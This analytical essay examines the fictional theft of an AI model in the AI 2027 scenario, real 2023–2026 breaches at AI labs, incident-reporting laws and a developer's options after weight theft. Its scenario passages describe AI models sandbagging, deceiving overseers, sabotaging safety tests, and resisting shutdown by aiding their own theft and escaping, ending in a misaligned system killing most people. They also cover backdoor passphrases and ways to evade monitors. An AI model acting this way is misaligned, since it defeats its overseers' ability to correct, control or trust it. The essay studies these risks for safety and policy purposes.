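Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives reasons to think Agent-2 was a sensible target. A thief would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model, because a government such as Russia's lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but it would have little reason to if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. The weights also reveal little about how to build the next model. Banerjee sees more value in stealing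 an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He writes that if a lagging country stole one that made this research five times faster, it could leapfrog its rivals much more easily. He also thinks a thief might get only one chance to steal a model, though he would not be surprised if it got many.

He allows one exception to his point about research methods. A model trained on its developer's internal documents may have learned some of the company's secrets, and a thief could get them by asking the model. This could well apply to Agent-2, since OpenBrain trains its models partly on its own code.

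### The theft and the retaliation

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government, which is most interested in the model's hacking ability. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract. China steals Agent-2 before the requirements can make a difference.

An insider with administrator's access, who may be a spy, a blackmail victim or just careless, gives the attackers access to 25 servers running Agent-2. Each server sends a different 4% of the model's weights, about 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid an obvious surge in traffic. The servers encrypt the data as it leaves, but the attackers have already taken the key from them and can decrypt the pieces in China. The theft takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's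 leaders, who tell the White House.

In the scenario, the American government learns of the theft quickly. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) reports two small polls of people at AI security workshops. In the first, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. In the second, ten people put the chance that the American government would learn of such a theft within a month at 47%. Dean, who also co-wrote the scenario, raised this estimate a little because the fictional government is already watching OpenBrain closely.

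If nobody had noticed the theft, OpenBrain would have had no new reason to hurry, but also none to improve its security, so a second theft would have been easier.

In the story, the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious damage, because China has by then moved 40% of its AI computing power into the Tianwan site and cut it off from outside networks. The United States and China both reposition military forces around Taiwan. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and makes preventing another theft their top priority.

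OpenBrain responds mainly by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres. By May its best model is Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, which would take more than three months to steal using the February method. China could still mount a much larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect it in advance. Slow connections do not protect algorithmic secrets, which one spy keeps passing on until August, when the government starts wiretapping OpenBrain's employees.

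### What the weights were worth

By August 2027, DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. It is two months behind, and its research multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

These figures fit together fairly well. Suppose DeepCent drew level in March, once it had the stolen model running properly, and then made half as much progress as OpenBrain for five months. If OpenBrain had worked at a constant speed, DeepCent would be two and a half months behind by August. But OpenBrain's multiplier rose from about 4 to 25 over that period. If it rose at a steady percentage rate, OpenBrain did half of the work in the last month and a half, which is how far behind DeepCent would be. The scenario's two-month gap lies between these results. It also matches the multipliers, since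 OpenBrain's was 10 in June.

OpenBrain's two-month lead is larger than it sounds, because between June and August the company does as much research as people would do in nearly three years without AI. At its August speed, DeepCent would need more than three months to do the same work. OpenBrain's six-month lead in mid-2026, when its multiplier was about 1.5, amounted to only about nine months of research without AI. The theft therefore leaves OpenBrain with a shorter lead in August than it had a year earlier, even though its technical advantage is greater.

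Dean's estimates show how quickly the benefit of the theft wears off.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The theft comes between the first two rows. DeepCent's share hardly changes between them because Agent-2 had just raised OpenBrain's multiplier to 3. Without the theft, DeepCent's share in February would have been about half and falling. The stolen model gives DeepCent a one-time lift almost to OpenBrain's level, and then OpenBrain pulls away with models that DeepCent does not have. OpenBrain finishes Agent-3 only about a month after the theft.

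DeepCent's shortage of chips matters so much because AI research requires experiments as well as programming. The stolen weights give DeepCent AI programmers, but it has to supply the chips to run them and their experiments. In March, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at work, which together can do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet OpenBrain's methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because adding programmers soon stops helping much, and researchers still have to choose experiments and find the chips to run them.

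The stolen weights do give DeepCent some know-how. DeepCent's chips are older than OpenBrain's and of several kinds, which makes them hard to use together. DeepCent has Agent-2 work on the problem, and within about a month the company is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. By contrast, the Soviet physicists who copied the American bomb had to do all such work themselves.

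In calendar time, China's lag falls by two-thirds, from six months before the theft to two months in August, compared with a fifth to a third in the Soviet case. But if OpenBrain continues at full speed, DeepCent's lag grows to three months by November 2027.

### Two months and the decision about Agent-4

In September 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 does better on some alignment research when engineers add random noise to the model, as though it had been holding back. Tools for reading its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking control when its task gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are tempted, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

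In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the decision passes to a committee of company and government representatives. The story then splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. By November China is frightened enough to offer major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders see no point in stopping while they are winning. The two countries' misaligned AI systems later arrange a sham peace treaty between themselves. In 2030 the system they jointly designed kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

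In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from communicating privately and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about past work, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a new line of models that reason in readable English. The first, Safer-1, has an AI R&D progress multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

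Safer-2, which arrives in January 2028, is the first model in this ending that is both aligned and as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Caution has therefore delayed OpenBrain by about three months. That is a month longer than its lead at the time but only half its lead before the theft, so in this version of events OpenBrain loses first place by pausing, but would have kept it without the theft. The three months are an assumption of the story and depend on AI systems doing much of the research. Real alignment work could take much longer.

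OpenBrain regains the lead because it has more chips. The President uses emergency powers to sell it most of the computing power of five other American companies, with their leaders' agreement. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50%. By February 2028 its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. A developer that can gain computing power this way has less reason to fear using up its lead, because it can expect to regain it.

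The two-month gap makes stopping harder to defend, but the vote could still go either way, and it is 6–4 in both endings. A longer lead doesn't make OpenBrain's leaders more careful in the race ending, where they reject a pause even though DeepCent is three months behind.

The theft does harm mainly by putting two hurried developers close together in the race. Neither ending depends on the stolen model being badly misaligned. The scenario's technical notes describe Agent-2 as mostly aligned, with some tendency to flatter. DeepCent's own training makes its later models misaligned. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects this but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick alignment method that does not work.

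The slowdown ending also shows how a warning could fail. In June 2028 American diplomats tell China that its newest model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese officials suspect a trick. They agree to run American tests on their own computers, using older models to build and run the tests, which find no sign of misalignment. The Americans reply that the suspect model may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running the data centres' security. Letting a thief repeat the developer's tests is therefore not enough if the suspect model can interfere with them.

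### Would the lead have been small anyway?

If China had stolen nothing in February and had followed OpenBrain's path six months behind, it would have reached Agent-2's level in August, with a multiplier of about 3 instead of 10. With half the chips, it would probably have taken longer. On these assumptions, the theft saves China at least four months.

But the stolen weights do not account for all of China's progress. The last spy tells China how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain is planning for Agent-4. Agent-2 had a multiplier of only 3 when China stole it, so much of DeepCent's rise to 10 must have come from further training and other people's ideas. The scenario includes no estimate of how far behind China would have been with the secrets but without the weights. If most of the gain came from the secrets, protecting the weights alone would have preserved much less of the lead.

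The team does not seem to expect China to close the gap by ordinary means. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* points to a post explaining why the team thinks America will stay ahead in the near future.

A more serious problem for the argument is that OpenBrain has American rivals. The scenario puts them three to nine months behind in late 2025, which leaves China as the closest threat after the theft. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the real leading American companies were only zero to two months apart. As with Aschenbrenner's argument, a company with rivals this close is under race pressure with or without a theft.

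The American government can reduce competitive pressure at home by forcing rival companies to merge or stop, as it does in the slowdown ending, but it has no such power over China's DeepCent. Keeping the weights out of China preserves a lead that the government could use to give safety work more time, if it were willing to restrain all the American companies together.

### Why China steals only one model

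The story depends on China failing to steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. The team considered a second theft about as likely as not when it wrote the scenario. It left one out because OpenBrain and the government could make another attempt slower and harder with little effort, and because a rival only two or three months behind would gain less from a second theft.

The first of these reasons depends on the file being large. Dean expects the leading model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 by December as methods improve, which would halve the time needed to steal it over a given connection. If most of a new model's skill came from further training of an older one, a thief who already had the older one might need to copy only the changes, or might learn them from the new model's answers. OpenBrain also takes until December to reach the highest security level, which is designed to withstand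 the most determined state attacks. Dean's ten forecasters gave a real American data centre of comparable size a 41.5% chance of reaching that level before 2028.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. DeepCent may be only two months behind in August, but stealing Agent-4 in September would have given it nearly two months of progress at OpenBrain's fastest pace.

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a second theft. In the original story, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its cybersecurity. In Veld's version, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets the next Chinese theft attempt succeed and hides the evidence. The American government later orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, unaware that DeepCent has a copy.

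DeepCent's researchers read the American evidence of misalignment with the help of their own model, which has already allied itself with Agent-4. They come to suspect that Agent-4's real offence was refusing to serve American ambitions. They eventually start to freeze their copy as a precaution, but it has already passed on much of what it knows, and it escapes onto other computers before they finish. By November the United States is behind China for the first time.

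Veld's variant requires Agent-4 to be extremely capable and to keep its plan secret, so it is less likely than an ordinary second theft. But it exposes a gap in the original scenario, where OpenBrain has good reason to distrust the model in charge of keeping thieves out.

### Is sabotage underrated?

After the failed retaliation in February, sabotage plays a fairly small part in the story. Dean estimates that American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 3% in April 2027, 10% in August and 40% in December. Chinese attacks never slow OpenBrain by more than 5%, because DeepCent's models are worse at hacking.

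These numbers come partly from his poll. The ten forecasters thought sabotage could gain the United States an extra month of lead within three months only if its AI could handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as China's AI could. Dean estimates that OpenBrain has a fourfold advantage in August and a fiftyfold one in December. American sabotage therefore becomes powerful only after the October vote on Agent-4. A longer lead at the time of the vote might have made a pause easier to accept.

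Ten people's guesses about a kind of conflict that has never happened are weak evidence. The team was unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, and assumed that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out. If attacking were easier, the United States might have undone much of the theft's effect in the spring by sabotaging DeepCent's research before the stolen model was fully in use. China could then have done the same to OpenBrain, and both companies would have progressed more slowly.

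Slower progress might not mean more time for safety. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent has to check its training data repeatedly in case American hackers have tampered with it, which takes up effort that could have gone into alignment. Successful sabotage could also lead to war. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres, and some Chinese officials want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Sabotage may well be able to do more damage to the thief than the scenario suggests, but it would still be a risky way to protect a lead.

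### How the predictions for 2026 have fared

As of December 2026, the theft in the story is still two months away, but readers can already check the events that lead up to it. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario. At 75%, AI able to replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story. The group had become more confident of an early date during the year, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

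Forecasters at FutureSearch, which made its own estimates alongside the AI 2027 team's in 2025, had found the scenario far-fetched and expected slower progress. A year later they described many of its specific predictions as "scarily close" to what had happened.

The predictions about China have a mixed record. AI Futures Project still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power, and it estimates that China lags by about seven months, close to the six in the story. But it has seen no sign that the Chinese government has merged the country's AI companies or made computing power an overriding priority. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found a similar pattern in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, where the technical forecasts held up much better than the political ones. The theft of Agent-2 combines a technical forecast about what an attacker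 could do with a political forecast about what the Chinese government would choose to do.

The scenario was probably too optimistic about security. In it, OpenBrain is protected against crime syndicates and insiders by mid-2026. AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents. It acknowledges that their weights may be better protected than the rest of their systems. A thief in early 2027 might therefore face weaker defences than the one in the scenario, but the Chinese government has not yet shown the determination that drives the fictional theft.

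## OpenAI's 2023 breach and the choices after a theft is discovered

In *AI 2027*, the leaders of the fictional OpenBrain promptly tell the White House that someone has stolen their model. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about a real but smaller theft in early 2023, when a hacker copied details of the company's technology from internal messages. The public found out only in July 2024.

The hacker took no weights, but a developer whose weights were stolen would face the same early decisions about whom to tell and what to change, followed by harder ones. If alignment is hard, any response should be judged mainly by whether it leaves more time for safety work and whether anyone would use that time.

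### What OpenAI lost, and whom it told

The hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the *New York Times* report that revealed the breach. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the theft was limited to algorithmic secrets, or fragments of them.

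OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, NDTV reported. The executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual rather than someone working for another country, so they did not consider the breach a national security threat and did not inform law enforcement.

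Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other countries from stealing its secrets. He left in the spring of 2024. He said OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information and that the dismissal was political. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised were not the reason he left. He later alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the *Times* published the details on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting.

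OpenAI's silence is easier to defend by the standards of the time. Even in mid-2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the *Times* that her company's latest model would probably not do great harm if someone else had it, though it might help a bad actor later.

The weakest part of OpenAI's decision was judging for itself who the hacker was. A competent state hacker would try to look like a private individual, and an intelligence agency could have compared the break-in with others it knew about. OpenAI could also have told the FBI in confidence, so wanting to avoid publicity was not a good reason not to report the breach.

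### Break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In April 2026, a few members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and kept using the model regularly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

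One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where the model was online from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

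These people were using the model on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the accounts or moving the model. Neither step would stop a group that had copied the weights. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that if a random forum had got in, China must have done so already. That is speculation, and stealing terabytes of weights is much harder than guessing an address. He is more convincing when he argues that a leak was bound to happen because about 40 companies, and so probably thousands of people, had access.

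The case also counts against OpenAI's reasoning in 2023, because small details about how a developer organises its work, which may look harmless, helped outsiders find a restricted model.

Later in 2026, two security companies broke into the systems of leading AI developers and reported what they found. Researchers at Hacktron AI used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and then OpenAI's private code. They started in July with a flaw connected to Discourse, software made by a supplier. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected logins and paid the researchers $6,500, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

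In October, AI agents belonging to a company called Cathedral reached Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including messages between employees, but no source code or weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

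Both companies acted quickly once they knew, but the intruders had explained to them how they got in. After a real theft, the developer would have to work that out for itself.

### What the law requires when weights are taken

Two American states and the European Union have written reporting rules that mention model weights, but only the European rule clearly covers a quiet theft.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the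 developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft of weights that has not caused death or injury does not by itself trigger either deadline.

New York took a stricter approach at first. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, covered the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report such an incident, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The bill text from the New York State Senate also listed unauthorised use of a model, so it would have covered the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview if that use had met the same test.

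The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the theft clause with California's wording, including the condition that someone dies or is injured. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

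The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The code treats the copying of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one has been harmed. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signed the code must report such a breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved.

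| Rule | Must a developer report theft of weights if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Yes, if there is evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | State attorney general and homeland security division |
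| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office in the state's financial services department, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Five days | EU AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |

Suppose a foreign spy copies an American developer's weights and uses them only for research. Under these rules, a developer that had signed the EU code would have to report the theft to Brussels within five days, but not to California or New York. Government contracts or financial regulations might impose other duties. Both state laws can also require a report, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls and the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. If a misaligned model helped thieves steal it, as Agent-4 does in Veld's story, the developer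 might have to report the model's conduct to the states even though it would not have to report the theft to them.

The EU code also has gaps. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The code's chairs describe the underlying obligations as applying to the most advanced models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. The code defines the copying of weights broadly, to include access to or transfer of weights or "associated assets" in secure storage (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). This definition probably would not have covered the forum messages stolen from OpenAI.

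Signatories have to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the remaining risk. A developer could therefore treat a theft as resolved while the thief was still using the model.

Penalties are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. New York's amended law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI. The original caps were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's cap is $1 million per violation.

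The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so developers can report in confidence. But the reports go to state offices, which are allowed but not required to share them with the federal government. The federal agencies that know most about foreign spies might never see them.

### The developer's first decisions

The developer needs to know which version of the model the thief copied, whether the copy is complete, and whether the thief also took the software that runs it or the methods used to train it. It also has to check whether the thief is still in its systems or has altered the original model. Fireworks AI needed about a month after its first bulletin to confirm that someone had accessed model data, so a report due within five days would often leave most of these questions unanswered. The EU code lets developers record what they do not know yet and fill it in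 later.

Overestimating the loss is dangerous too. In 1950, fear of what Fuchs had given the Soviet Union helped push the United States into an all-out hydrogen bomb programme before anyone had checked the design. A developer should assume the worst when replacing passwords and searching its network, but not when deciding how fast to train its next model.

**Telling the government.** A company can search its own records, but only a government can ask its spies whether a foreign laboratory has suddenly improved, and it may also know who was behind the break-in. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil, Everett Smith and colleagues used the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three scenarios for testing whether the American government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. They treated such emergencies as time-sensitive. The government should therefore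 decide before any theft which official the developer calls, who examines the evidence, and who can approve a warning to the thief or an attack on the thief's computers.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before reporting a theft. Officials might leak the news, impose costly controls or take over the company. Disclosure can also add to race pressure if the news makes every rival hurry, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues implies. A confidential report avoids much of that danger, but it doesn't warn other developers that the same intruder may target them.

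Closing the thief's route quickly matters most if the copying is still going on. A five-terabyte file takes about 11 hours to send over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, so cutting the connection after three hours would leave the thief with about a quarter of the file. Once the thief has all of it, the choice is less obvious. Investigators sometimes leave an intruder's access open to learn who the intruder is and what else they have reached. That could be worthwhile for a few hours on a system with nothing valuable left to steal, but it would be too risky on one that holds the next model.

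The developer should also stop using the stolen model to guard its network. A thief with the weights can privately test its copy for inputs that make the model ignore an attack, then try them on the original. If China had stolen Agent-1 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have needed a different model to guard its network.

A developer that discovers a theft has to decide whether to keep training its next model while it closes the route the thief used. Suppose the next model would put the developer four months ahead of the thief, and closing the route properly takes one month. If the thief has a 40% chance of stealing that model too while the route is open, the developer loses an average of 1.6 months of lead by continuing and one month by pausing. The two losses are equal when the chance of a second theft is 25%. The developer might do better than either by continuing on computers with no outside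 connection, if it has them.

This calculation covers only the lead, not whether the next model would be safe. A developer that thinks the stolen model is misaligned has a separate reason to pause, because that model may have helped train the next one.

### What a government can do

Prosecution rarely restores lost lead time. Fuchs confessed to MI5, Britain's domestic security service, five months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and American prosecutors charged Russian officers over NotPetya more than three years after the attack. An arrest can help if the thief is an insider or a criminal who has not yet passed the file on. The prospect of prison may also discourage other insiders, but criminal charges pose little threat to a foreign intelligence service.

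Sanctions can slow a thief that is short of chips by restricting sales of new chips and chipmaking equipment, and access to rented computing power abroad. They work best against a thief that plans to expand, because chips already in its data centres will keep running. They also take time to have an effect, while a thief can use the stolen model at once.

A government can stop lawful users from using a model much faster than it can stop a thief. In June 2026, a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access. An order like this works because the developer or its partners run the model. It would not have stopped a foreign government from running a stolen copy in its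 own data centre, and it could leave friendly defenders without a tool that the attackers had.

The government could also take control of the project, or of several competing ones. This could gain a good deal of time if American rivals were only a month or two apart, because one authority could make all of them wait. It could also share its chips among them and require the same safety tests. But a takeover would not slow the thief, and it might slow the developer for reasons unrelated to safety, for example if many employees had to wait for security clearance. Under federal and California law, OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality, and policy researchers told the *Times* that shutting out foreign talent could seriously hold back American AI. A takeover would also give a few officials great power over the technology, and other governments could see it as the start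 of a bid for dominance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose a policy based on sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would let a rival gain overwhelming power through AI if it could prevent this. A state that saw a rival about to succeed could damage the rival's training runs with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack its data centres. If every state knows that its rivals can do this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

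The same proposal recommends keeping weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups, and warns that an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would provoke the sabotage it was meant to avoid. To make the threat of sabotage more stable, it suggests that states agree on how attacks would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of each other's projects.

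If this worked, a theft would matter less, because neither the original developer nor a thief that had caught up could make a final dash. Both could then spend longer on safety, so in principle the proposal offers more time than any ordinary retaliation.

Critics doubt that it would work in practice. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a state would see a decisive project in time and whether it could reliably stop one. Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the first problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). During the Cold War, a government could usually tell whether somebody had launched a nuclear attack. A research programme has no such clear moment, so a nervous government might attack too early and a confident one too late.

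A theft makes a rival's progress harder to observe. Training a strong model normally takes a rival many months and a large group of chips. A thief skips that stage, so others might not notice its progress until they see the results. Its data centres may be visible from space, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are running a stolen model.

Destroying a stolen model is close to hopeless because the thief can keep spare copies on ordinary disks and needs only one to survive. Sabotage therefore has to target the thief's chips, power supply or research with the model. This could delay the thief for months, but it also invites attacks on the original developer's data centres. If both sides lose the same amount of progress, the developer's lead stays as small as the theft left it, although both have more time before they reach dangerous capabilities.

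A developer could more subtly train a hidden weakness into its model, so that a secret phrase would make any stolen copy useless. But a thief might find the weakness or remove it with more training, and anyone who learned the phrase could use it against the developer. The developer would also be deliberately building a model that hides something from its users, which is at odds with trying to show that the model hides nothing.

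Deterrence is therefore more promising before a theft than after one. The threat of a response might persuade a government that stealing a model is not worth the trouble, but carrying it out successfully would require finding the right data centres and damaging them without starting a war.

### Speeding up, pausing and negotiating

The most natural response to a theft is to speed up and rebuild the lead. This can work if the developer has more chips than the thief. Suppose they are level after the theft, but the developer moves twice as fast. In eight months, the thief makes as much progress as the developer made in four, so it needs another eight months to reach the point the developer has reached. Each month of racing therefore gives the developer a month in which it could stop and do safety work.

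That exchange is risky for the developer, even if it sounds fair. For the first eight months it would rely heavily on a model it had not finished testing, and by the end it would have a more capable one that might take longer to make safe. It would also have to stop when the time came, and OpenBrain's leaders in the race ending of *AI 2027* show how easily a company that is ahead can find a reason to continue.

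Pausing at once gives the developer time for safety work but lets the thief move ahead. It makes most sense if the developer has good reason to think the model is dangerous, since racing with it could cause the disaster that the lead was meant to prevent. A pause alone does little about the thief's copy, so it is more useful if sanctions, sabotage or an agreement also slow the thief down.

An agreement could allow more time for safety work than the developer's lead ever did, because both sides could wait until the work is done. Theft may even remove one obstacle to an agreement. A government that is far behind may refuse to stop because stopping would make its weakness permanent, but two governments with the same model have less to lose from a freeze. This has some support from Fudenberg and Koh's result that equally advanced firms can both choose to pause, as long as the technology is not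 too far ahead of safety knowledge and both sides recognise the danger.

The hard part of an agreement to stop using the stolen model is verifying it. The thief may not admit that it has the model, and either side could keep using it in secret. Negotiators could avoid the need for an admission by agreeing to limits on all large AI projects without mentioning the theft. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. They could check a limit on the number of chips running more easily than a promise about which model the chips were running.

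Warning the thief requires less cooperation than a treaty. The developer tells the thief about known faults, or shares methods for finding and correcting them, and hopes the thief will act on the information out of self-interest. The thief has less reason to trust the developer than Microsoft had to trust the NSA. A warning doesn't give the developer more time, but it can persuade the thief to take time it otherwise wouldn't have taken.

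Sharing safety methods is risky because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a secret police force. Test results can be safer to share than training methods, because they show the thief that its model has a problem without giving it a better product. But a careless thief could train the model to pass those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

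### A stolen model that its developer distrusts

Suppose a foreign government has just copied a developer's best model and plans to use it throughout its own AI research. The developer has not released the model because it needs eight more months of safety work. The developer's testers have noticed that the model sometimes behaves differently when it seems to believe nobody is watching, and they think there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned.

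To compare the options, assume that a misaligned model has a 60% chance of causing a disaster for each party that relies on it heavily, and that an aligned model has no chance of causing one. These numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

If the developer speeds up and both parties rely on the model, the chance of a disaster is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or 42%. If the developer withdraws its copy and says nothing, only the thief's use is dangerous, and the chance is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

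Now suppose the developer also warns the thief. The thief might suspect a trick, so we assume the warning has a 40% chance of working. If the thief acts on it, by withdrawing its copy or testing it properly, its risk falls from 30% to 5%. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, or 20%.

Sabotage could help, but an attack on the thief's data centres would also make a friendly warning harder to believe. If the attack cut the warning's chance of success from 40% to 20% and only delayed the thief's use of the model, the risk would rise to 25%.

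| Developer's response | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Speeds up and relies on the model | 42% |
| Withdraws its copy and says nothing | 30% |
| Withdraws its copy and attacks the thief's data centres, with a warning | 25% |
| Withdraws its copy and warns the thief | 20% |

Sabotage would be better than a warning alone if it had more than a 20% chance of stopping the thief for good, or if the developer used the delay to gather stronger evidence. Without new evidence, the delay would only postpone the risk. If several extra months of testing produced evidence strong enough to give the warning a 60% chance of success despite the sabotage, the risk would fall to 15%.

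In the example, withdrawing the model also makes the developer's warning about it more believable, because giving up its own best model is a major sacrifice. A developer that warns its rival about a model while racing ahead with the same one will probably convince nobody. The thief would need some way to confirm the withdrawal, such as a visit by inspectors or a drop in the developer's use of its chips.

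The warning should let the thief check the claim without trusting the developer. The developer could send the tasks on which the model behaved strangely, records of what it did and instructions for repeating the tests. The thief should run the tests on isolated computers and have people or a different model judge the results, so that the suspect model cannot interfere, as the one in *AI 2027* may have done.

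This leaves out what the thief might do with an aligned model. In the example, there is a 50% chance that the model is aligned, in which case the developer has given up months of progress to a rival government for nothing. Somebody who fears that government more than a misaligned model could reasonably prefer to keep going, but the case for doing so weakens as the evidence of misalignment grows. If the chance that the model is misaligned rises from 50% to 90%, speeding up carries a risk of about 76%, and the thief is less likely to dominate the world with the model than to lose control of it.

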